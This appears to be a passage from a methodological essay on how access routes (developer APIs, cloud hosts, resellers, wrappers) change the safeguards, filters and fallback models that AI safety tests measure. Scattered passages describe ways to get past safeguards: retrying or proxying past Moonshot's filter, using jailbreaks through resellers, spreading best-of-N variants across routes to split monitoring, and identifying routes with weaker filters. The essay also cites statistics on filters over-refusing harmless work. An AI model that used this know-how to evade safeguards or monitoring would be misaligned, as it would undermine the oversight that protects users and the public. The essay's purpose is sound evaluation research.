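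The comparison of whole countries is less convincing. Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, at 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight online models (DeepSeek V3, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) were available from Russia. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated more than any other model, and the missing models included GPT-4.1, which moderated least. Russia's rate might be high only because of which models were available there. Testers who compare routes should calculate the difference for each model before averaging.

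Lipphardt and colleagues also added the user's location to the prompts for a local copy of Qwen 2.5 and found no significant change. If that is typical, any real effect of location comes from the service, not the weights. But they tried this on only one model.

### Filters that act before the model

The cleanest comparison of two routes comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), in which researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, questions about annual reports. Moonshot's own API refused 20 of the questions as "high risk". The researchers then sent the same 20 requests through another company's proxy, which passed them to the same Moonshot servers, and got answers to all of them.

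The refused questions were harmless. Eight concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, and the researchers attribute those refusals to a political leader's name. Four concerned a state-owned bank, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose annual report mentions protests in Hong Kong. The last six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter seems to have refused them by mistake.

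In this comparison, the API either returned an error or answered the question, so classifying the results doesn't take the subtle judgment about moderation that the comparison of web apps did. It also shows that the refusals did not come from the model's weights, because the same model answered when the filter did not block the question. How the proxy avoided the filter is less clear. Moonshot may treat the proxy's account differently, or the proxy may have retried blocked requests until they went through.

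Retrying might well work, because Moonshot's filter is inconsistent. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers gave models a guessing game that required reading up to 1,024 short encyclopedia texts at once. Moonshot's API, this time serving Kimi K3, refused seven of eight games at the largest size and let the eighth finish. In another check, it blocked the same prompt ten times in a row, although it had let that prompt through twice before. Z.ai, another Chinese company, rejected every prompt of the largest size sent to its model GLM-5.3.

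Neither company's error message identified the offending text, so the researchers split the texts into two groups, tested each, and kept dividing whichever group the filter blocked. Finding the texts that triggered Moonshot's filter took 105 requests. The researchers accepted a block after one request but a pass only after three in a row, because a single chance pass would have sent the search into the wrong half. BreadCrumb used a similar rule for DNS, where one injected answer counted for more than any number of unanswered queries.

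Companies outside China also use these filters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusals by several models over time. DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and classed it as an invalid request, even though the request was correctly formatted. GPT-5 also returned an error that cited safety reasons, which OpenAI's documentation did not list. Counting refusals automatically can mislead, since 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first round of data collection were about the length of the text, not its content.

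*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted such blocks separately from refusals in the model's own words. The researchers sent 200 prompts to each of 16 models through the routing service OpenRouter. Blocks by the service accounted for 9.5% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.5% from Grok 4.20 and 3.0% from the versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The models with published weights from Meta, Mistral and Qwen had none.

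Any host can add a filter to a model with published weights. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, through a free host on OpenRouter. The host returned an error for 123 harmful prompts, while harmless requests to the same model went through within a second. The paper concludes that a filter on the route rejected the prompts before they reached the model. Someone running gpt-oss-120b on their own computer would not encounter that filter.

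In that study, gpt-oss-120b was one of the judges, so the filter removed some of the judge's verdicts. Something similar happened in *Dual Standards*, where the researchers wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but Google's API blocked every attempt for safety reasons. A language model used as a judge also has an access route, and its safeguards are most likely to interfere on the most harmful material. If a tester drops the blocked cases, the results will be missing the responses that matter most.

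### Safeguard settings and account types

Safeguard settings can change a model's results even on prompts unrelated to safety. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested three configurations of Claude on the same reasoning problems: Fable 5 alone, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone.

Opus 4.8 alone refused only one of 1,080 problems, but it was much weaker at solving them. Fable 5's safety classifier stopped some of the problems, which the researchers describe as a 16% tax on the model. A benchmark score for Fable 5 therefore depends on whether the customer has switched on the fallback. In a pilot test, Opus 5's classifier refused all 27 problems. Adding a system prompt saying this was a benchmark did not help.

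Account type affected the results of *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents in restricted computer environments. OpenAI screens requests for cybersecurity risk and gives more freedom to organisations it has approved for security work. The researchers didn't have that approval, and the screening ended some attempts at a task while identical attempts continued. Claude Opus 5 was also blocked, 38 times with a message about a cybersecurity topic. The researchers kept the affected attempts in their totals, which is the right choice for measuring what an ordinary customer gets. An approved organisation would probably get a higher score from the same model, but the study didn't test this.

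### Resellers

Resellers offer access through undocumented routes, often at lower prices than the developer's or in countries the developer doesn't serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They started with papers from two conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model's API used at least one reseller. Some published findings about named models may therefore describe something other than those models.

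The researchers compared three popular resellers with the developers' own APIs between September and December 2025. For the safety test, they used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. They took 150 harmful requests from two standard collections and disguised them with four known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o-mini scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers averaged the scores over three runs.

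Gemini looked safer through the resellers. With one jailbreak, its harmfulness score on the first collection was 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through each of the three resellers. On the other collection, the scores were 0.95 and about 0.82. Gemini also scored lower through the resellers with the other three jailbreaks.

Results for GPT-5-mini were less consistent. With one jailbreak, a reseller scored higher than OpenAI's API on both collections, 0.04 against 0.02 on one and 0.05 against 0.01 on the other. With a different jailbreak, the same reseller scored well below OpenAI's API. The differences for DeepSeek-Chat were smaller and also went in both directions.

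These gaps differ more in absolute size than in ratio. A score of 0.04 is double 0.02, but over 100 requests the difference amounts to about two fully harmful answers, compared with about 23 for Gemini's gap of 0.23. Chance could plausibly explain the smaller gap but is a poor explanation for Gemini's, which appeared at all three resellers.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards, either. The judge checked whether an answer was valid as well as harmful, so a model that gives poor answers scores low even if it never refuses. Gemini seems to have given worse answers through the resellers. On medical exam questions, it got 84% right through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Identity tests matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supply the real model but cut its reasoning. If so, the lower scores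 are a side effect of providing a cheaper service, not a sign of stronger safeguards.

Three supposedly separate companies produced nearly the same scores. They may buy from the same supplier or use the same settings, in which case their scores count as one observation.

The safety test used only disguised requests, so its results are little evidence of how a reseller handles a plain harmful question. They also can't represent the other 14 resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Still, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards through a reseller may overstate or understate the risk, and can't know in advance which.

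### Official cloud hosts

Zhang and colleagues excluded services that document where requests go, such as Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter. These are the routes that matter to most companies that buy AI. No one appears to have published a study comparing one private model's refusals of the same harmful prompts through the developer's API and through an official cloud host. The available evidence is limited and mostly indirect.

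Some of the evidence comes from studies that ran into a host's filter while measuring something else. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) tested whether models obey the safety policies they state. When the researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini a question about hunting a person, Azure's filter blocked it before the model could generate anything. They counted this as a refusal and recorded that the filter was responsible. Through OpenAI's API, the same question might have been refused or answered.

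Better evidence shows that hosts of models with published weights differ in other ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used data from late 2025 on 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices tended to stay close to the developer's, but speed, maximum prompt length and error messages varied more. None of the study's four research questions concerns refusals, but the errors still matter for safety tests. An API can fail with the wrong status code or an empty message, which makes it even harder to tell a filter's block from an ordinary fault.

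The closest study to the missing comparison is about biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. Each group of three prompts set the same task for different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a pathogen under the strictest controls. The researchers reached the models through Anthropic's API, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock.

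The four Claude models refused 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 13% for the other companies' models. At the middle level of risk the figures were 93% and 17%, and at the highest level 100% and 25%. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Claude. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about 6 to 78, because it is based on only 18 models.

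Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to the access path rather than the weights. Their main argument is that 99.8% of Claude's refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a fixed filter rather than case-by-case decisions. But their scoring rules automatically gave this code to any response that came back marked as filtered, and in a smaller follow-up test, most of Claude's refusals came back with that mark. The uniform code is therefore at least partly a product of the scoring.

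Other results in the paper support the same conclusion better. The mark is direct evidence that something outside the model stopped the response. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials, although the researchers had set both models to vary their answers at random. Two models deciding separately would be unlikely to agree so closely, so a shared classifier is a more natural explanation. When the researchers tried four alternative system prompts on two Claude models, the models still refused every prompt at the two higher levels of risk.

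The study does not establish whose filter it was. At different points, the paper attributes the mark to Bedrock, OpenRouter and Anthropic's own API. If the filter is Anthropic's and accompanies the model everywhere, a customer should get nearly the same refusals on every official host, but if it belongs to one host, the refusals could disappear on another. Sending the 141 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 through both Anthropic's API and Bedrock, and repeating the test on each, would help distinguish these possibilities.

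## Listing the routes and the safeguards on each

Anyone who compares access routes should first make a table with a row for each route and a column for each safeguard layer. Such a table would have narrowed down whose filter stopped the prompts in *RefusalBench*. Testers can fill in much of it from the companies' documentation before sending any requests.

Each cell needs one of four entries: the layer is on by default, the customer can add it, it is absent, or the companies don't document it. Testers should write "not documented" instead of leaving the cell blank, because readers may take a blank to mean there is no safeguard.

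Every entry also needs a date. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that customers could use Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days of storage, with human review. By October, AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS stores and reviews this traffic and Anthropic doesn't receive it. AWS's page for Fable 5 gives the June terms, so a tester could find either answer in official documentation. For *Beyond Training*, Ansari saved dated copies of the vendor documentation, which is a sensible precaution here too.

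### The hosts' own filters

Microsoft filters the text going into and out of the OpenAI models it sells in Foundry. The filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each text as safe, low, medium or high in each category. By default, it blocks anything rated medium or high, according to Microsoft. A violent scene in a novel that doesn't glorify the violence counts as low and passes, while instructions for hurting someone count as medium. The default settings also check prompts for jailbreaks and responses for protected text and code.

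Malware and dangerous biology are not among these categories, although some requests about them might count as violence. The filter therefore overlaps very little with Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers. A request for an exploit can get past Microsoft's filter even when the filter is working as designed.

Microsoft trained and tested the filter's four main categories in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages, so a test in English can't show how well the filter works in Arabic or Hindi.

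Any customer can set the threshold for each category to low, medium or high. Low is the strictest setting because it blocks everything rated low or above. Customers need approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't accepting new ones. A tester with an ordinary account can therefore loosen the filter but can't remove it. Each *deployment*, a customer's named copy of a model on the platform, has its own settings, so two deployments in the same account can block different things.

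When the filter blocks something, the customer gets either an HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter" or a response whose finish_reason field has that value. According to UK AISI, its tool Inspect also records a stop by Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter", although Anthropic's API calls it a "refusal". A tester who keeps only Inspect's label therefore can't tell whether the host's filter or the developer's caused the stop.

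Amazon leaves text filtering on Bedrock to the customer. AWS attributes refusals there to the model's training, the developer's use policy and AWS's own abuse detection. Customers can add a configurable filter, Guardrails, which they build and attach themselves, so two companies using the same model on Bedrock can get different enforcement. AWS says customers can also use Guardrails with models hosted elsewhere, so a Guardrails block does not prove that a request went through Bedrock.

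AWS checks images for child sexual abuse material even if the customer hasn't asked it to. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a blocked request returns an HTTP 400 error called ValidationException. On one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests), customers get the same error if their data-retention setting doesn't permit the model they requested. The error's name alone therefore doesn't show that a safeguard blocked the request.

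Google runs a similar image check on the Claude models in its Agent Platform, which some documents still call Vertex AI. The check covers images in requests but not the model's output. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes no setting for relaxing it. A blocked request returns the success code 200 and a field called blockReason. Google's non-streaming example misspells the field's value as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT", while its streaming example spells it correctly, so a script should check for the field rather than match an exact value. Google documents the filters on its own Gemini models separately.

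Of the three hosts, then, only Microsoft documents its own filter for harmful text that is on by default for Claude and OpenAI models.

### What runs on Claude when a cloud company sells it

Anthropic lists its most capable models, including the Fable and Mythos series, as Covered Models. The company promises in *Covered Models* that the policies for these models "follow the model" to every platform. It adds that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic", even for customers exempt from data retention.

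According to the hosts' documentation, customers who buy Fable 5 from a cloud company still get Anthropic's classifiers. AWS warns Bedrock customers that Fable 5's classifiers block requests on cybersecurity and biology. Google Cloud distinguishes its own image check from the filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models".

However, the classifiers may not be the same version on every route. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in its apps and on its own platform on 6 August 2026. Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Vertex AI and Foundry were "to follow", according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic operates two of those four routes, Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry, so even routes with the same operator can differ for a while. Anthropic doesn't say when the other routes received the update. A test on Anthropic's API that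 month could have been misleading about how Bedrock handled the biology prompts affected by the update.

The classifiers also block requests unrelated to weapons and hacking. Anthropic lists categories for help with building competing AI models, general harms, and attempts to make Claude reproduce its internal reasoning. A safety test that asks the model to write its thoughts in a scratchpad before answering could trigger that last category. The scratchpad instruction can be in a wrapper's system prompt, where the tester can't see it. The category field in the response helps identify such cases, but it is sometimes empty.

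#### Fallback to a weaker model

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's apps automatically switch to a weaker model, which complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find which model had done each task.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the apps, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. If they leave it on, the conversation stays with the weaker model after a switch, so a tester who enters 20 prompts into one chat may test Fable on the first few and Opus on the rest.

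Anthropic's API can cause a similar problem for customers who have enabled the fallback. For about an hour, the API stores which model answered and may send later requests in that conversation straight to that model. It identifies the conversation by its opening text, so an exact repeat of a test prompt might also go straight to the weaker model. The tester should save the usage.iterations field, which records each model that ran.

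On the cloud hosts, customers mostly have to write the retry themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the server-side fallback as a feature Foundry doesn't support, which agrees with UK AISI. Microsoft promises a substitute answer, but the customer's own software probably has to request it.

AWS has made a similar promise. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, writes that Fable 5 "automatically falls back to Opus 4.8" when its guardrails trigger. But *Claude Fable 5.1*, part of AWS's technical documentation, explains how customers can get a discount when they resend a refused request to Opus, which they wouldn't need to do if Bedrock switched automatically. The documentation is more reliable on this point because programmers have to build on it, but a tester could settle the question by sending one request that triggers the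 guardrails.

#### Monitoring and bans

Some safeguards look for attacks across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that tries hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt until the model answers. To reveal such patterns, Anthropic stores traffic to its Covered Models for 30 days unless it has exempted the customer.

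Which company holds this traffic depends on the route. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Foundry, and the edition of Claude that it manages on Google Cloud. For Bedrock and the edition that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor. An attacker who spread the variations over Bedrock, the Google-managed edition and Anthropic's API would therefore leave part of the pattern with each company. None of these documents describes a way to combine the records.

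On Bedrock, AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what the classifiers flag. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* seems to contradict this, describing Bedrock as not yet supporting "human review of automated safety flags". Perhaps AWS adopted the policy before it had a working review process, but neither company explains the difference. AWS's list also leaves out Fable 5.2, which Anthropic lists as available on Bedrock.

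On Foundry, Anthropic operates the service and reviews what its safety systems flag, even when the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged content could leave Azure for this review. Anthropic's documentation from November describes the flagged content as staying on Azure infrastructure, while classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems.

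AWS can suspend a customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock. Anthropic also claims the power to enforce its policy on all traffic, but it doesn't explain how it would act against a Bedrock customer whose prompts it never receives. The companies' documents don't state whether a ban on one route applies to the others. Testers also need to know this because a large batch of harmful prompts may get their account suspended, and any later failures would then be due to the suspension.

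### OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Foundry

The documentation for OpenAI's private models is less specific. On Bedrock, AWS stores classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, analyses it automatically and doesn't share it with OpenAI. AWS doesn't say whose classifier it is or what it is meant to detect. The page describes only analysis after the fact, so it gives no reason to expect flagged traffic to be blocked.

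Microsoft documents its own filter on Foundry in detail, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards run alongside it. The hosts also don't document whether the screening that affected *Permission Denied* would apply to cybersecurity tasks that customers send to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock or Foundry. The table entry should be "not documented", even though it is natural to assume that the developer's safeguards come with the model.

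### Customers with relaxed safeguards

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes cybersecurity safeguards for vetted customers. The eligible access routes changed several times in 2026. In July, Anthropic accepted applications from users of its own services and Foundry, but not from users of Bedrock or Vertex AI. By October, it was also accepting users of Google's platform and Bedrock customers exempt from data retention.

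According to the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access allows organisations to develop exploits and run authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. The tiers apply to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Approved users may still run into some blocks.

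On a Team plan, approval applies to every user. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns it to particular roles, and on the API, to particular workspaces (separate areas within an organisation's account). Two colleagues using different workspaces can therefore send the same prompt to Opus 5.5 through the API and get different results. If more people in an API organisation have approved access than its tier allows, all its workspaces lose it until the number comes down. A tester should record the workspace, role and tier, and check them again at the end of the test.

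### Routing services and wrappers

A routing service can forward a safeguard's signals or lose them. A sample response in Cloudflare's *Claude Fable 5* includes the fields that Anthropic uses to report a refusal, so a tester could recognise a classifier stop. Cloudflare adds its own field, but in the sample it shows only the type of key used for the account, not which server ran the model.

For any routing service, the table needs separate entries for the service's own moderation and for the company that hosts the model. If the service can choose among several hosts, each needs its own row. If the service doesn't name the host that answered, the tester can report a result for the service but can't attribute it to a specific host.

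The makers of wrappers seldom publish the instructions and filters they add. Some also offer settings to business customers. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, administrators can relax the protection against harmful content for staff such as police officers, social workers and doctors, according to kurtsh (2026), in *INFO*. An employee who tests Copilot at work may be testing settings the employer chose.

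Some wrappers can give users access to a model with safeguards that its developer has relaxed for them. According to documentation archived by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the code editor Cursor lets a company apply for Anthropic's program so that one group of its staff can use certain Claude models "without cyber safeguards". Other staff would keep the normal safeguards in the same editor.

Anthropic limits how far a wrapper's maker can extend this access. Approval normally covers only security work on the maker's own systems. The maker needs separate permission to use the access for customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. A public chatbot built on Claude should therefore have the standard cybersecurity safeguards, but this depends on a contract that the maker could break.

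Consumer products may also treat minors differently. For each wrapper, the tester should record the user's age listed on the account, the subscription, the product version and any safety setting that the user or an administrator can change.

### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever hosts the model decides which safeguards to put around it. Controls that depend on a platform do not apply to a model running locally. Ansari treats the developer, the company that deploys a model and the user as separate potential adversaries, partly because a deployer can lie about which model it is running.

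Microsoft says it applies its default filter to all models in Foundry except audio models, regardless of who developed them. This should include models with published weights. The default includes a jailbreak check for OpenAI's private models, but Microsoft describes that check as optional for the wider catalogue, so the tester should look at the settings of the actual deployment.

AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's private models on Bedrock, but exempts gpt-oss-120b and three related models, whose weights OpenAI has published. The exemption is reasonable, since anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could run these models on their own hardware. But it means "OpenAI models on Bedrock" needs more than one row.

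A host can also alter how a model runs, for example by compressing its weights, which may change the model's answers even if the filters stay the same.

### Region, version and streaming

A server outside the region a tester selects may handle the request. AWS offers Fable 5 in Frankfurt only through its global option, which may process the request anywhere in the world. Of the regions AWS lists, only Northern Virginia can keep a Fable 5 request within the region. On the Google-managed edition of Claude, only Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are available from a single named region. For newer models, the narrowest choice is the United States or the European Union, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

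Settings can also differ between regions within one account. AWS's data-retention setting applies only in the region where the customer chose it. A customer who has enabled Fable 5 in one region may get an error in another, and a test script could miscount that error as a safety block.

There is little public evidence that filters themselves differ by region. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *How to explain the difference of behavior of Content filters*, Doumerc (2024) reported that a filter with strict settings worked for GPT-4o in Sweden Central but did nothing in two other regions, and that this happened in two separate Azure subscriptions. The regions also returned the filter's results under slightly different field names, so they may have been running different software versions. The post is an anecdote without prompts or counts, and nobody from Microsoft replied to explain it. It is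 a good reason to include region in a test, but it is too weak to support a claim that Microsoft's filters vary by region today.

In another forum post, from early 2026, jaehyung1.lee, a customer at LG Electronics, complained that Microsoft's filter had begun to give lower severity ratings to prompts it used to block. This is also an anecdote, but it shows why the record should include the date even when the customer has changed nothing.

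The word "version" can refer to several things. In Foundry, the model version setting decides whether Opus 5.5 runs on Microsoft's or Anthropic's infrastructure. The default is Microsoft's, where the model has fewer tools and only basic web search. On Google's platform, programs also specify an API version, and Anthropic currently offers two, dated October 2023 and October 2026. The documentation doesn't link the API versions to different safeguards, but the tester should still use the same one throughout and record it.

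The way a program sends its requests also matters. Streaming changes what the user sees when a classifier acts partway through an answer. Many testers also use batch processing, submitting a large set of requests together and collecting the results later. In a batch, Anthropic marks a refused request as "succeeded", and a request that includes the server-side fallback returns an error. Switching from single requests to batches to save money therefore changes the route being tested.

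### A completed example

The table below covers Claude Fable 5.1 as the companies documented it in autumn 2026. Fable 5.2 is newer, but the hosts' documentation for it has more gaps. Trained refusal has no column because it should be the same wherever the weights are the same.

| Route | Anthropic's blocking classifiers | Host's own filter | Answer from a weaker model | Who stores the traffic and reviews flags |
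| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude app | On | No separate host | Automatic, but the user can turn it off | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's API | On | No separate host | If the customer enables it | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | On; version not documented | Not documented | Through the customer's own code; server-side option not documented | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | On; version not documented | Image check; Guardrails if the customer adds it | Through the customer's own code | AWS |
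| Google Cloud, managed by Google | On; version not documented | Image check on requests | Through the customer's own code | Google stores it; reviewer not documented |
| Microsoft Foundry | On; version not documented | Unclear | Through the customer's own code | Anthropic |

The table for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, looks quite different. The last row covers the free host from *Code as a Weapon*, and its evidence comes from the study's results rather than documentation.

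| Route | Filter around the model | Misuse monitoring | Who controls the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tester's own computer | None, unless the tester adds one | None | The tester |
| Amazon Bedrock | Guardrails if the customer adds it | Exempt from the 30-day storage of flagged traffic | The customer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Text filter, blocking medium and high by default | Not documented | The customer, for each deployment |
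| Free host on OpenRouter | Probably a filter, since 123 harmful prompts returned errors | Not documented | Probably the host |

The Claude table's entry for Foundry is "unclear" because two documents conflict. Microsoft says its default filter covers all models except audio ones. Anthropic says it operates Claude in Foundry itself, and mentions only its own safety systems. Microsoft suggests checking that the filter is active by sending a prompt that should exceed one of its thresholds. A tester could send such a prompt, in one of the eight supported languages, to a Claude deployment and to an OpenAI deployment with the default filter. If both return a "content_filter" error that names one of Microsoft's categories, the filter covers Claude too. If only the OpenAI deployment returns that error, the filter probably doesn't cover Claude.

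## Choosing routes when hosts share weights and filters

A popular model can easily have a dozen access routes, more than most testers can cover. Several of these routes often offer the same weights and filters under different brand names, so testing all of them would add little. The tester has to work out which routes could plausibly differ.

### Results that are not independent

Suppose a tester sends the same harmful prompts to Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API and through Amazon Bedrock, and gets only refusals from both. The Bedrock test is good evidence that Bedrock has Anthropic's blocking classifiers, but it adds little evidence that they catch what they should. Both routes use the same weights and have these classifiers, which AWS says return the same "refusal" signal on Bedrock as on Anthropic's API. If the classifiers miss some kind of request, they probably miss it on both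 routes.

Network paths overlap, as access routes do. Bhaskar and Pearce found many paths to each Chinese destination, but few source addresses escaped censorship, so many of those paths presumably led past the same filters. Access routes differ from network paths in degree. Censorship researchers can get a new path by changing a port number, while a model may have only six routes, all dependent on one developer's weights.

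### Finding a gap and estimating an average

Suppose one of six routes lacks a filter, and any test of that route would reveal the gap. A tester who picks one route at random has a 1/6 chance of finding the gap. Testing three different routes chosen at random raises the chance to 1/2, and only testing all six guarantees that the tester finds it.

Estimating an average is a different problem. If a prompt gets a harmful answer on one route, it will often get one on the others, so six results for the same prompt are worth less than six results for different prompts. The standard measure of this is the *effective number*. Let k be the number of results per prompt and r the average correlation between them, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. If each result has variance v, their average has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent results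 has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Six routes with r = 0.5 therefore count as 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent routes. A tester who sends 100 prompts through all six gets 600 responses, but their average is about as precise as one from 171 independent responses. More routes would barely help, because at r = 0.5 the effective number can never reach 2. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only if all the results are equally variable.

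No one appears to have measured r for access routes, but several researchers have measured it for language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent judges, and the panel did not clearly beat its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation between ten judges' errors was only 0.206, yet the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average by a factor of about 2.85. Routes to one model share its weights, so their results may well be more strongly correlated than those of judges built on different models.

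*SynthAVE* (2026) suggests, by analogy, that a route with different safeguard layers should add more than another route with the same ones. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and adding a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

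However, the effective number of routes does not help testers find the least protected one. Suppose a judge scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and every answer on route B scores exactly 0.2 higher than the answer to the same prompt on route A. The correlation is 1, so the formula counts the two routes as one. A tester who dropped B as redundant would miss the weaker route, because correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how high they are.

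Averages can also hide a weak route. If five routes give harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the sixth to 30%, the average is under 7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a more suitable rule for scoring the model against attackers who get several attempts. The model passes only if no attempt gets unsafe help. Under the same rule for routes, a model's safeguards hold only if they hold on every route an attacker can use.

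### A procedure for selecting routes

The tester can start from the table of routes and safeguard layers and do the following:

1. Group the routes by shared layers. Put two routes in one group only if the documentation shows that they have the same layers, and treat "not documented" as a possible difference.
2. Test one route from each group.
3. Add routes that have many users, weak documentation or recent changes, even if they belong to a group that already has a tested route.

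Brand names are a poor basis for grouping routes. Claude Platform on AWS belongs with Anthropic's own API, not with Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic runs the service with the same model names and request format as its API, though with a separate pool of computing capacity. Customers of the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud can connect it to Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and responses, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Doing so adds a screening layer, so the tester should treat that setup as a separate route.

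The six routes to Fable 5.1 in the earlier table show how grouping routes by operator can help. Anthropic operates four of them (the app, its API, Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry), AWS operates Bedrock, and Google operates the sixth. A tester who can test only three routes and picks one per operator is certain to include Bedrock, the route that would be affected if AWS had set up its service wrongly. Three routes picked at random would leave Bedrock out half the time.

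If the gap is equally likely to be on any one of the six routes, testing one route per operator is no more likely to catch it than testing three routes at random. The tester always includes Bedrock and the Google-managed route, but if the gap is on one of Anthropic's four routes, the tester has only a 1/4 chance of picking that route. The overall probability is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 + (4/6 × 1/4) = 1/2, the same as for random picks. Grouping by operator helps only to the extent that routes run by the same operator share gaps.

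Routes run by the same company don't always get filter updates at the same time. Anthropic runs both its own API and Claude Platform on AWS, but it updated Fable 5's biology classifier on the API first. This is why the third step is needed.

The choice of routes also depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Routes to test first | Routes to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the weights do? | One route with as few filters as possible | Usually none |
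| What does a typical user get? | The most used routes, at default settings | Less used routes, until the untested share of use is small |
| What does the least protected route allow? | One from every group, at the loosest settings an ordinary customer can choose | Undocumented and recently changed routes, then the rest of each group |

If the test concerns the typical user, the tester can stop once the untested routes have too small a share of use to raise the average much. Companies seldom publish each route's share of use, so the tester will normally have to estimate it and state the estimate.

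Someone looking for the least protected route can't stop after testing the most popular ones, because an attacker can use a route that has hardly any ordinary users. Testers who cover every group of hosts may still miss gaps within a group. Their report should name the weakest route *tested* and list the routes left out.

### When one route is enough

Each extra route requires an account, code for its request format, and someone to judge the additional responses. The tester may also have to pay for refusals. On every platform, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model produces any output, but not for those its cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. Anthropic intends the charge to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive, but safety testers have to pay it too.

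With a fixed budget, a tester may therefore learn more from one route. In the example above, 600 responses from six routes gave an average about as precise as 171 independent responses would. Sending 600 different prompts through one route would give a much more precise average, though only for that route.

Using a single route also makes sense when the question is about the weights. OpenAI ran its main tests of unsafe answers on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was acceptable. It says its jailbreak tests measure only one layer. Readers can use such results, but not as a measure of how often ChatGPT users or Bedrock customers get harmful answers.

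A model's trained refusals can differ between two accounts that reach identical weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who wants to describe the weights should find out whether the service gives the model any information about the account.

### Testers with unusual access

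Government institutes and hired experts often test a model before its release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or switched off. This lets them find problems early, but the version they test may differ from the one the public gets.

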